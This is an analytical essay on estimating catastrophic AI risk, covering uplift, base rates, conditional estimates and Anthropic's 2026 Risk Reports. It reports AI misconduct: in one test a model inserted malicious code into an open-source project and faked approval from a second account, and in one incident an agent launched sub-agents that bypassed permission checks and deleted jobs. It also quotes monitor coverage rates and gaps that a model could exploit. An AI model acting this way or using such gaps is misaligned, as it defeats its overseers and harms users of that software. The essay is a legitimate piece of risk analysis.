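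The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they observed without AI, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated a 1.42-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. The group with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The AI models of mid-2025 probably gave novices modest help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating this as a worst case, because newer models, better tools and more practised users could all increase the effect.

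The trial also has the wrong baseline for estimating a single developer's uplift. The comparison group had no language models, while the other group could choose between three companies' models, so the ratio measures the models' combined effect. Measuring Firm A's uplift would require a comparison group with access to every model except A's. If the rivals' models were nearly as good, the difference would be small, and detecting it would take a large trial. By the usual formulas, detecting even a 1.42-fold increase from a success rate of 6.6% would take more than 1,000 people in each group.

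Even an exact ratio would not be a probability. To convert it, a firm has to multiply by a base rate, here the probability that a catastrophe of this kind would happen without help from AI:

Uplift = base rate × (risk ratio − 1)

Suppose the ratio of 1.42 applied to a whole attack (the trial doesn't show this, since participants didn't have to obtain materials or carry out a complete project). If the base rate were 1 in 10,000 per decade, AI would add 0.0042 percentage points, or about 1 in 24,000. If it were 1 in 100, AI would add 0.42 percentage points, or about 1 in 240. These estimates differ a hundredfold, and no laboratory result could show which is closer to the truth.

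Uncertainty in the ratio also makes the absolute change uncertain. With a base rate of 1 in 100, the credible interval for that change runs from a reduction of 0.26 percentage points to an increase of 1.62.

A firm has to get the base rate from outside sources, such as past attacks, intelligence about hostile groups, and the state of public health defences. It also has to consider whether AI changes how many people try. Everyone in the trial was paid to attempt the tasks, so the ratio reflects only AI's effect on the chance of success. If AI also doubled the number of attempts, the overall ratio would be 2 × 1.42 = 2.84, and the added risk would be more than four times as large.

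When an attack would be impossible without AI, as in the example of Firm A's attacker, the base rate is zero, so the firm can't calculate a ratio. It has to estimate the probability of a successful attack directly.

### When rivals respond

The calculations so far assume that rivals do the same thing whether or not A acts. Suppose instead that A's release of a new model leads two rivals to rush their own releases and test less, which raises each rival's risk from 1% to 2%. Without A's release, the total is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. With it, the total is 1 − 0.999 × 0.98² = 4.06%. A's uplift is 2.07 percentage points, about twenty times the 0.1% risk from its own model, and nearly all of it comes from the rivals' systems.

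A firm can speed up its competitors without meaning to. For example, if American companies developed AI more slowly, Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from by distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and worse models and algorithms to steal. Williams and colleagues describe a similar effect on safeguards, where one company that weakens its protections may prompt others to do the same to stay competitive.

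Rivals could also become safer in response. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top", in which others adopt its published safety techniques and copy the practices that attract good staff. He believes such a company could leave the world at less risk from AI than if the company did not exist, which would make its uplift negative. If A's example led each rival to reduce its risk from 1% to 0.8%, the total would fall from 1.99% to 1.69%, even after including A's own 0.1%.

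Amodei's evidence is mostly his own experience. When people accept a job at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but it doesn't show what the companies would have done otherwise, and Amodei has an obvious interest in the conclusion. He accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

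If A can't tell whether its rivals' risks will end up at 0.8% or 2%, it still knows the total to within a factor of 2.4, but not whether its uplift is positive or negative.

### What a six-week delay achieves

The difficulty also applies when a firm holds back. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled the effect and estimated that the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

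A six-week delay can have such a small effect partly because Anthropic postponed a training run but did not stop its research. Rivals also limit the effect. Suppose developer A would be the first to build a system with some dangerous capability, and a rival would follow ten days later. If A is six weeks late, the rival gets there first, and the world has only ten extra days before the capability exists. If A was already behind the rival, its delay adds no time.

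The time gained is therefore the shorter of A's delay and A's lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposts a passage in which Amodei says that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A lead within that range could be longer than six weeks or close to zero. Anthropic knows how long it delayed its own training, but it can't calculate the delay's effect on the world without a model of what everyone else is doing.

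The AI Futures Project also modelled a rule under which companies would wait before using each new model for AI research. Lifland reports that a 14-day wait, maintained throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, and finds 37 days from a 14-day wait and 126 days from a 60-day wait. These results are broadly consistent, but they come from the same model, so an error in it could affect them all.

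None of these figures is a change in the probability of catastrophe. To convert days into probability, a firm would need to know how much each extra day of preparation reduces the risk, which depends on how researchers, governments and other companies use the time.

### Comparisons that hold when levels are uncertain

Many decisions need only a comparison, which is the main reason to keep estimating uplift despite these problems. Williams and colleagues argue that a model's absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on context, and leave little evidence. Comparisons can still be meaningful when the underlying probabilities are uncertain.

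Suppose A has to choose between two filters. One blocks 50% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed with A's model, and the other blocks 90%. The better filter leaves one-fifth as much of this risk, whether there are three potential attackers or three thousand, because the number of attackers scales both risks equally. A can therefore choose the better filter without knowing the base rate. But it needs the base rate to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, or whether the better filter is worth a large extra cost. And if blocked attackers can get the same help from a rival, the better filter may reduce the world's risk much less than it reduces the risk from A's model.

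Safety regulators already use comparisons of this kind. Williams and colleagues cite GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Such a comparison works well when the existing system has a long safety record, but an AI company's previous model may have been in use for only a few months.

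A comparison between policies can also hold when the size of their effects changes. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan models a lab that divides its computing power between improving its models, safety research and serving customers. One policy gives safety research extra computing power taken from serving customers, mostly early on. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, this policy reduces it to 51%, and if it is 25%, to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research.

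A lab that accepted the model could therefore adopt this policy without deciding whether the risk was 25% or 75%. But the policy removes 24 percentage points of risk in one case and 11 in the other. To publish the size of the reduction, the lab would have to say which starting level it believed.

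## Estimating the total under stated assumptions about everyone else

A lab can work out what follows from each starting level of risk even if it cannot say which one it believes. In the formula for the total, a conditional estimate gives P(catastrophe | s), the probability of catastrophe if the outside world is in state s, but not P(s), the probability of that state. An engineer can calculate the chance that a bridge collapses in a five-metre flood without knowing whether one will happen. Similarly, a lab can estimate the risk in a world it has described without predicting that the world will turn out that way.

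### Building the estimate

Suppose Firm A wants to know the chance that someone uses AI in a biological attack that kills more than 100,000 people in the coming year. It starts by writing down what it assumes about everyone else (the figures are again invented):

- twenty groups attempt such an attack, and none of them could succeed without AI;
- every developer's filters are as good as A's, and a trick that gets past one developer's filters gets past them all;
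- public health defences stay as they are now.

A then estimates the risk from its own model under those assumptions. From its own tests, it estimates that each group has a 5% chance of getting past the filters. From laboratory trials, it estimates that a group with the model's full help has a 2% chance of producing a usable pathogen. Epidemiologists estimate a 20% chance that releasing the pathogen would kill more than 100,000 people. Multiplying these gives 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000 for each group. With twenty independent groups, the probability that at least one causes that many deaths is 1 − 0.9998²⁰ = 0.40%.

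Finally, A publishes the figure and the assumptions together, because the figure can change a great deal when a single assumption does:

| Change to the assumptions | Probability in the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40% |
| Forty groups make an attempt | 0.80% |
| There are three developers, and each group gets a separate 5% chance against each one's filters | 1.1% |
| One rival's filters stop only half the groups, and every group uses that rival's model | 3.9% |

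*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), sets out a general method for such estimates. The method is borrowed from industries such as nuclear power, where engineers trace the sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core. The assessor follows each path from a feature of the AI system to a harm in society and records the evidence and assumptions at every step. Because historical data are scarce, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend placing likelihoods in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of giving precise probabilities. Firm A would then report "between 0.1% and 1%". The first two rows of the table fall in that band and the other two in the next one up, so even a broad band depends on the assumptions.

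*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives an estimate of this type. If AI raises the share of science graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year. (This implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.) Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the work and gave similar medians, though all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

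### If every developer were like Anthropic

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic assessed both its marginal risk and the risk under the similar-practices assumption ("if all AI developers had models and practices similar to ours") for each of four risk categories. For sabotage by a misaligned model, it gave both the same verbal rating.

A weakness of uplift is that two firms with equally helpful models can each report adding nothing. Assuming that the whole industry behaves as the firm does addresses this. The firm can't use a rival's poor safeguards as an excuse, because it has assumed that every rival's safeguards are as good as its own.

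Anthropic's policy also attaches obligations to the result. Suppose the company concludes that systems like its own pose high risk across the industry, but wants to continue partly because its marginal contribution is small. It must then publish what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If its small contribution is a major reason for continuing, the decision also needs explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, in addition to its chief executive. GovAI points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that assessing both kinds of risk lets the company signal its view of risk across the industry.

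Under this assumption, Firm A doesn't need to know what its rivals' models can do or how well their safeguards work, which are the two hardest things to learn about them. It no longer has to consider rivals whose risks range from 0.01% to 5% a year. If its own risk is 0.1% a year, it can assume each rival's is the same. With two rivals, the total is then 0.30% a year, provided the three risks are independent.

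But Anthropic's wording doesn't specify how many developers there are. With ten developers like A, the total would be 1.0%. The wording also doesn't specify whether they would fail together, which is more likely when developers are so alike. If they all failed in exactly the same circumstances, the total would be 0.1% regardless of how many there were.

The assumption covers only AI developers, so attackers, governments and society's defences also stay unknown. Anthropic's analysis of sabotage describes eight routes to disaster. In one, its model undermines research inside another AI company, and the assumption helps because it implies that company would monitor the model as Anthropic does. In another, the model distorts decisions inside a major government, and the assumption gives no information about how closely the government would watch the model. Anthropic acknowledges that it knows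 less about how outsiders use its models than about its own use. In February, it had no monitoring aimed at sabotage by models in outside use, beyond ordinary channels for reporting problems.

Freely downloadable models are harder to classify. Anthropic guards its model weights, the files needed to run a copy of a model. If every developer had similar practices, nobody would publish weights, and one of the main routes to misuse would gradually disappear. Anthropic may not have intended the assumption to rule out published weights, but read literally it does, and it therefore describes an industry considerably safer than the real one.

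The phrase "models similar to ours" also describes the models a company has when it writes its report, but total risk covers a period during which those models will improve. Mowshowitz notes that the August edition of Anthropic's report assesses misalignment only in Anthropic's current models, and he would like it to include projections for future ones. A company could further assume that everyone else's models will improve at the same rate as its own, but it would then have to forecast its own progress.

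The assumption also makes the whole estimate depend on how accurately A estimates its own risk. When A's rivals were at 5%, a tenfold error about A's risk hardly changed the total. In an industry of ten firms like A, discovering that A's risk was 1% instead of 0.1% would raise the total from 1.0% to 9.6%, because A would have made the same mistake about all ten.

Such mistakes are a practical concern. METR (2026) found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. When Anthropic published that report, its biological-weapons filters were off on the contractor platforms that The Next Web later wrote about. "Practices similar to ours" therefore meant the practices that Anthropic believed it had. If every other company had copied Anthropic's actual practices, they would all have had the same gap.

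### Asking experts for conditional figures

A firm can also obtain conditional estimates by asking a panel of forecasters. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did this for the Forecasting Research Institute in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

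The participants first gave a baseline, without any stated condition. They then said how their answer would change under thirteen scenarios for what AI could do, and under scenarios with safeguards. The institute gives these medians for the experts:

| Condition | Annual probability |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
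| AI enables 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to do so, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row combine measures by companies and governments. Developers would keep their most capable models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's restrictions). Major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase above the baseline. No developer could put them all in place by itself, because it can't require DNA suppliers to screen.

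These figures cover all human-caused epidemics, including any in which AI played no part, so they are not estimates of total AI risk as defined here. Subtracting the baseline would not give AI's share either, because the baseline already includes whatever progress in AI each expert expected.

An expert's baseline estimate limits how likely they can think the condition is. Suppose an expert gave the median answers, 0.3% without any condition and 1.5% if AI matches the virologists. The 0.3% has to be an average over worlds where AI matches them and worlds where it doesn't. Even if there were no risk in the worlds where it doesn't, the expert could give AI matching the virologists a probability of at most 0.3 ÷ 1.5 = 20%. If the risk in those worlds were 0.2%, the probability would have to be about 8%.

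Most participants thought that AI wouldn't match the top team until after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the team by April 2025. An expert who still stood by both answers would have to raise the overall estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%.

People may not want to make that change once a condition has come true. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a later survey by the institute of 77 forecasters (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists). The event they forecast was slightly broader, since it also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. By then AI had passed the virology test, yet the median probability for 2028 was again 0.3%.

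The two panels contained different mixes of people, so this doesn't prove that anyone failed to update. Forecasters could also have good reasons not to move all the way to 1.5%. An expert in the first study might have taken an early pass on the test as a sign that AI would also be much better at everything else an attacker needs. If models then passed the test without those other abilities, the condition was met in a milder form than the expert had imagined. The estimate depends on what the forecaster assumes about the details that a short condition leaves out.

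The later survey used a more practical condition, the result of a laboratory trial. Participants forecast the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices with AI did no better on the three core tasks than novices without it. After learning the results, the 65 who answered a second survey lowered their median probability of an outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. The institute also asked forecasters to imagine a 2026 repeat of the trial with newer models. The median probability of an outbreak was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group completed the core tasks, against 5% of the others, and 1.3% if half the participants succeeded.

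The forecasters thus associated a fivefold improvement in the laboratory with roughly a doubling of risk. The formula for uplift would have multiplied a 0.3% base rate by five, giving 1.5%. The forecasters presumably gave a lower figure because many outbreaks don't depend on what novices can do. The definition included accidental releases, for instance.

A developer could use such answers directly by repeating the trial with its own model and reading off the outbreak risk that the panel associated with the result. It would not have to estimate the number of terrorists or assess hospitals itself, but it would be relying on the panel's judgements, and the panel's members disagreed widely. In the first round, a quarter of the forecasters put the baseline at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. The range narrowed considerably after they saw the trial's results and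 each other's forecasts. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign of greater consensus, though forecasters can also converge on a wrong answer.

### False and flattering conditions

The assumption that other developers follow similar practices is almost certainly false, since they have different models and safeguards, and Anthropic has never suggested otherwise. This makes an estimate that depends on the assumption easy to dismiss.

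An estimate based on a false assumption can still set a lower limit on the total. The family at the campsite knew that its neighbours were less careful than it was, so it could conclude that the total was at least 9.56%, the figure for ten careful groups. It did not need to know the exact chance that each fire would spread, which is much harder to find out.

Anthropic says in its policy that it broadly expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk. If it does, and if its rivals' models are at least as dangerous as its own before safeguards, its conditional estimate is a minimum for the total. A high figure would then be very bad news and a low one only weak reassurance, because the true total would be higher. If some rivals have much less capable models, however, assuming that they have Anthropic's models overstates the danger from them. Anthropic would then need to know whether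 its rivals' weaker practices raise the total more than their less capable models lower it before it could call its figure a minimum or a maximum.

A firm could also choose its assumptions to get a reassuring estimate. Firm A might know that one rival's filters stop only half of all attackers. It could still publish an estimate of 0.40%, stating the assumption that everyone's filters are as good as its own, and the statement would be accurate. With the rival's actual filters, the estimate is 3.9%, almost ten times as high.

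Publishing the whole calculation is a fairly good defence against this. A reader who can see the 5% in A's chain can replace it with 50% and get 3.9% in a few seconds, which isn't possible if A reports only that "the absolute risk is low". Wisakanto and colleagues complain that current assessments often lack a systematic record of their assumptions, so no one can verify how far their safety claims extend.

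The similar-practices assumption gives a firm less room to shape its estimate than most conditions would. The firm must assume that its rivals' practices resemble its own, so its estimate rises if its own safeguards get worse. But it can still choose how many attackers to assume and how good society's defences are. A rule requiring every firm to use the same assumptions would remove those choices too.

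### From the condition to the total

Even an honest and well-documented conditional estimate isn't the total. If C stands for the condition, the formula for the total becomes:

Total risk = P(C) × P(catastrophe | C) + P(not C) × P(catastrophe | not C)

Suppose A's condition has a 10% chance of being true, and the risk if it is true is 0.40%. This case adds 0.04 percentage points to the total. The rest of the total depends on the risk in the other 90% of cases, which A has not described. If the risk there were also 0.40%, the total would be 0.40%, and if it were 10%, the total would be 9.0%.

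The similar-practices assumption is even less useful here, because its probability is close to zero. A firm that knew P(catastrophe | C) exactly would learn almost nothing about the total from this formula. The estimate can help in other ways, for instance as a minimum, but nobody can derive the total from it by waiting to see whether the condition comes true.

People who favour conditional estimates can reply that the firm doesn't have to supply P(C). A government with intelligence about attackers, or an evaluator that has tested several companies' models, may be better placed to judge which assumptions are realistic. The firm would contribute what it knows about its own systems, and readers could add their own views about everyone else. This works only if the firm publishes estimates for conditions that somebody thinks are reasonably likely, and for enough conditions to cover most of what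 might happen.

It may also be hard to tell whether even a condition about the present holds. Anthropic ties some of its commitments to scenarios about its competitors, and admits in its policy that in many cases it "will not have enough information to determine that the relevant scenario applies". It says it will use its best judgement, so it still has to act under the uncertainty that a stated assumption sets aside.

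### When the firm's own actions change the condition

A firm's decisions can make its own assumptions false. In the earlier example, A's release of a new model led two rivals to rush, which raised each rival's risk from 1% to 2%. If A had assessed the release on the assumption that both rivals would stay at 1%, it would have correctly calculated a total of 2.09% under that assumption, but the release raised the total to 4.06%.

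A can avoid this by making an assumption about how its rivals respond to its decision instead of about their current level of risk. It might assume that each rival's risk rises to 2% if A releases the model and stays at 1% if A doesn't. It would then publish one conditional estimate for each choice, and the difference between them would be its uplift under that assumption. But to choose a realistic assumption, A needs to know how its rivals behave under pressure, which is part of what it hoped to leave out.

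Another problem with the similar-practices assumption is that it ties A's estimate for the rest of the industry to A's own practices. Suppose ten developers, including A, each pose a 0.1% risk, and A halves its own risk by improving its safeguards. A's conditional estimate of the total falls from 1.0% to 0.5%, as though all ten had made the improvement. If the other nine don't change, the total risk falls by only about 0.05 percentage points.

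The conditional estimate also exaggerates the effect of A becoming less safe. If A dropped a safeguard and doubled its own risk, the estimate would rise to 2.0%, but the real total would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points. The estimate is therefore a demanding test of whether A's practices would be good enough if everyone adopted them, but a poor guide to how much A would change the real total by acting alone.

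## What developers' risk reports estimate in practice

Anthropic's Risk Reports from February and August 2026 contain many measurements and a verbal rating for each threat. The August report also gives numerical probabilities for a chain of events that ends in a catastrophe.

### What Anthropic's rules ask for

Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic has to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly available model, as well as internal models that could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. The company analyses its own risk for each threat model, then gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report.

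Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. Its strictest rules on marginal risk require a comparison with competitors and approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But those rules apply only if Anthropic decides that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry. It has rated every threat "low" or "very low" in both reports, so it hasn't yet had to publish such a comparison. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "high", so Anthropic must judge when the rules apply.

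None of these rules requires a probability. Anthropic wrote on its policy updates page that the new reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the policy itself calls for analyses, assessments and determinations, which a company can give in words.

The policy requires outside review only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the published report leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important. The Trust can also request a review. Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one for the August report and thinks it should next time. METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, but Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and expect different terms for future work.

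### The ratings and what they leave out

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI (in August, "misalignment in high-stakes settings") | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible (later revised to low) | Low but not negligible |
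| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Labels this similar are easy to mix up. A cybersecurity blogger who went through the document the day after it came out wrote in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that automated research "stays" at low, though the February rating was "very low".

In February, Anthropic used one rating for each kind of weapon to describe both its marginal risk and the risk under the similar-practices assumption. The same word can fit both risks even when their sizes are very different. Suppose Anthropic's models added only 0.01 percentage points of risk because attackers could get nearly the same help from a rival, while an industry of similar developers would pose a risk of 0.1%. Someone could reasonably call both "very low", and readers couldn't tell that one was ten times the other.

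The threats behind the ratings also changed between the two reports. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons. The February version covered AI that could significantly help a team of attackers make one. The current version covers AI that could replace the scarce specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier. Mowshowitz considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes. The rating for novel weapons is the same in both reports, but this is weak evidence that the risk stayed the same, because Anthropic used a different threshold in each.

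Offensive hacking has no rating, though the blogger points out that it influenced much of the August report, including the misalignment rating. Mowshowitz finds it odd to leave hacking out of the main threats. In June, Anthropic proposed to governments that every large developer should have to assess four risks, including offensive cyber operations. The ratings therefore don't cover all of Anthropic's contribution to catastrophic risk, even by its own account of which risks matter.

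A developer's estimate of the risk from its own models should also include the chance that a government steals one, since the government could then remove the model's safeguards. According to the blogger, Anthropic designed its current security to stop criminal gangs, hacktivists and corporate spies. The company does not claim protection against sophisticated insiders or against governments with previously unknown hacking techniques, and says no leading developer has reached that standard.

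Anthropic's marginal ratings also leave out its effect on risk through other developers, which it mentions only as a caveat. This indirect effect can be the largest part of a developer's uplift. In February, Anthropic listed ways its work may speed up other developers. They can train on its models' outputs, pick up leaked techniques, or attract investment because Anthropic has shown that the business pays. It acknowledged that rivals might therefore build dangerous systems sooner, without comparable safeguards. It could not say whether faster progress raises or lowers risk overall, and called these effects "inherently difficult to quantify or analyze".

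The overall assessment doesn't combine the four threats either. Anthropic concluded in February that risks were low for each priority threat and that its work to date passed a cost-benefit test for society. If "low" meant up to 1% for each of four independent threats, the chance that at least one led to a catastrophe could be as high as 3.9%.

### Why the sabotage rating depends on the total

The threats are also hard to combine because Anthropic treats sabotage as something that could make a catastrophe more likely, rather than as a catastrophe in itself. For instance, a model might falsify safety research and so raise the chance of a later disaster. In February, Anthropic said it was prioritising forms of sabotage that could greatly increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe, and gave a proportional increase of 50% or more as an example.

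How many percentage points a proportional increase adds depends on the baseline risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Anthropic's models carry out sabotage that raises the probability of a global catastrophe by half. If that probability is otherwise 2%, successful sabotage raises it to 3%, and the expected addition is 1% × 1 percentage point = 0.01 points. If it is otherwise 20%, sabotage raises it to 30%, and the expected addition is 0.1 points, even though the evidence about Anthropic's models is the same.

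Anthropic has defined the harm from one of its four main threats as a fraction of the total risk, which makes it harder to argue that a firm can know its own contribution without knowing the total. Anthropic can estimate the chance of sabotage from its own evidence, but to turn that chance into a probability of catastrophe, it has to assume a level of risk for the whole world.

In February, Anthropic gave conditional estimates of sabotage risk in words rather than numbers. It would consider a serious impact "very unlikely" if AI couldn't reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed the AI's work. If AI routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, a serious impact would be "highly plausible", depending on how well people monitored the models and whether the models had dangerous goals. Readers can at least see from these estimates which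 changes to watch for, and Mowshowitz infers from the August report that people no longer do most of Anthropic's internal code reviews.

### A formula filled in with words

In the August report, Anthropic analyzes misalignment more formally and divides the expected harm into three parts. The first is harm from misalignment that arises naturally in training and acts through one of eight listed pathways, such as a model escaping or poisoning its successors' training data. The second is harm from naturally arising misalignment through any other pathway, and the third is harm from misalignment that a person or an AI deliberately introduces.

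Anthropic then breaks down the harm through the eight pathways by type of misalignment, and gives each type the same formula:

Expected harm = probability that the misalignment occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

This is a sound way to organise an estimate, and someone with a number for each term could multiply them, but Anthropic mostly describes each term in words. The table follows the claims at the front of Anthropic's report. Pervasive misalignment would show up across a broad range of situations, while context-dependent misalignment appears in circumstances so narrow that tests could easily miss it.

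| Type of misalignment | Probability that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since examples exist | Low | Safeguards "likely" to work |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | "Very unlikely" | Not rated | Safeguards "somewhat likely" to work |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Combined with harm in a single rating: low | Combined with probability | Safeguards "likely" to work |

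The wording in the table's second row is consistent with very different probabilities of catastrophe. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1%, suppose that such misalignment would lead to catastrophe 10% of the time without safeguards, and expect the safeguards to prevent 60% of those catastrophes. The result is 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04%. Another reader might choose 5%, 50% and 50%, which gives 0.05 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 1.25%, about 31 times as much.

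Rating risk in words also led to an inconsistency that would have been visible in numbers. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk to "low" while saying that its arguments probably still supported "very low". But it rated the risk from deliberately introduced misalignment, one part of the total, as "low". As Mowshowitz points out, the overall rating couldn't be lower than that, because the expected harm from all misalignment can't be smaller than the expected harm from one kind.

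Axios reported that the higher rating was a response to recent cybersecurity incidents. The blogger traces it mainly to tests of Claude Mythos 5 by the AI Security Institute, which had removed the usual safeguards and deliberately given the model internet access. The institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of the runs a model acted against real targets. In the most serious case, a model tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used a second account to fake approval for the change. Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts when it published the report, and it chose the new rating out of caution instead of deriving it from the formula.

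### What a numerical estimate of the safeguards might look like

Anthropic has enough data to roughly estimate some terms. For instance, it argues that most kinds of sabotage inside the company could cause a catastrophe only if a model attempted them many times, that monitoring would catch at least one attempt, and that staff would then respond.

Part of this argument is easy to calculate because Anthropic publishes how much its monitors read. One AI monitor reads both the instructions a model receives and the model's output. It covers 25% of potentially consequential actions in the most common coding tools, and 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model appears to be using tools. If a model made ten attempts in the common coding tools, this monitor would have a 94% chance of reading at least one. In the other traffic, the chance would be 2% for ten attempts and 18% for 100. A second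 monitor, which reads only the output, covers more of the traffic, so the chances with both monitors would be higher.

These calculations assume that the model doesn't adjust its behaviour according to what is monitored. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring can be switched off in simple ways and has gaps that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict. When Anthropic asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses, their answers didn't include these, which is mildly reassuring. The monitor also has to recognise problems in the records it reads. According to Mowshowitz, a second stage of filtering reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine problems. Researchers then review about 50 of the remaining records a week by hand.

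In one incident in the August report, an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with access to very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of those deleted many other jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions. It believes the agent that deleted them meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to check.

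Multiplying separately estimated terms would be a mistake, because the failures they describe can happen together. Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. He argues that if such misalignment exists, the company has already failed to detect it and probably hasn't prevented the harm either. The third term in the formula therefore has to describe how well the safeguards work when the failure described by the first term has already happened, and they may work much worse then than usual.

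Anthropic recognises a version of this problem. Its first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's supervision without being noticed. It says that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. As an example with invented figures, suppose that the annual risk is 0.01% if the first claim is true and 2% if it is false, and that there is a 10% chance that it is false. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.21%, and about 96% of it comes from the case where the claim is false. Improving the 0.01% estimate would therefore hardly change the total.

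The evidence for that first claim has weakened in one respect. It relies partly on models revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, and they might learn to disguise those intentions if training rewarded or punished them for what they wrote there. Anthropic therefore tries to keep the reasoning out of the grading, but it disclosed in its August report that the reasoning had leaked in again. This affected an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. The company had previously believed it had removed almost all such leaks.

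Mowshowitz also objects to the list of eight pathways. A company that prepares for each of them has shown that it can handle dangers it thought of, but this is weak evidence of how it would handle one it missed, much as students' marks on questions they have practised are a poor guide to their marks on new ones. The section left him slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected stronger arguments. He was inclined to call the risk "medium", though he added that nobody has strictly defined the difference between that and "low".

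### The chain for novel biological weapons

In February, Anthropic judged that each step towards an attack with a novel biological weapon (the attempt, its success and the weapon's release) was plausible, but that the whole sequence was "highly unlikely". Six months later, although it had called this threat "inherently uncertain", it gave ranges that, for ten groups, work out to a probability of between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade.

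The 400-fold range comes from multiplying a tenfold uncertainty about whether a group tries, a tenfold uncertainty about whether it succeeds, and a fourfold uncertainty about whether anyone releases the weapon. All three concern people outside Anthropic. Eliminating the uncertainty about success would still leave a 40-fold range.

The extremes exaggerate the uncertainty if the steps are independent, because all three inputs would have to be at the same end of their ranges to reach either one. If each input is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, so that 1–2% is as likely as 5–10%, there is a 90% chance that the result lies between about 1 in 5,400 and 1 in 180, a 30-fold range. The median result is 1 in 1,000 and the average is about 1 in 600.

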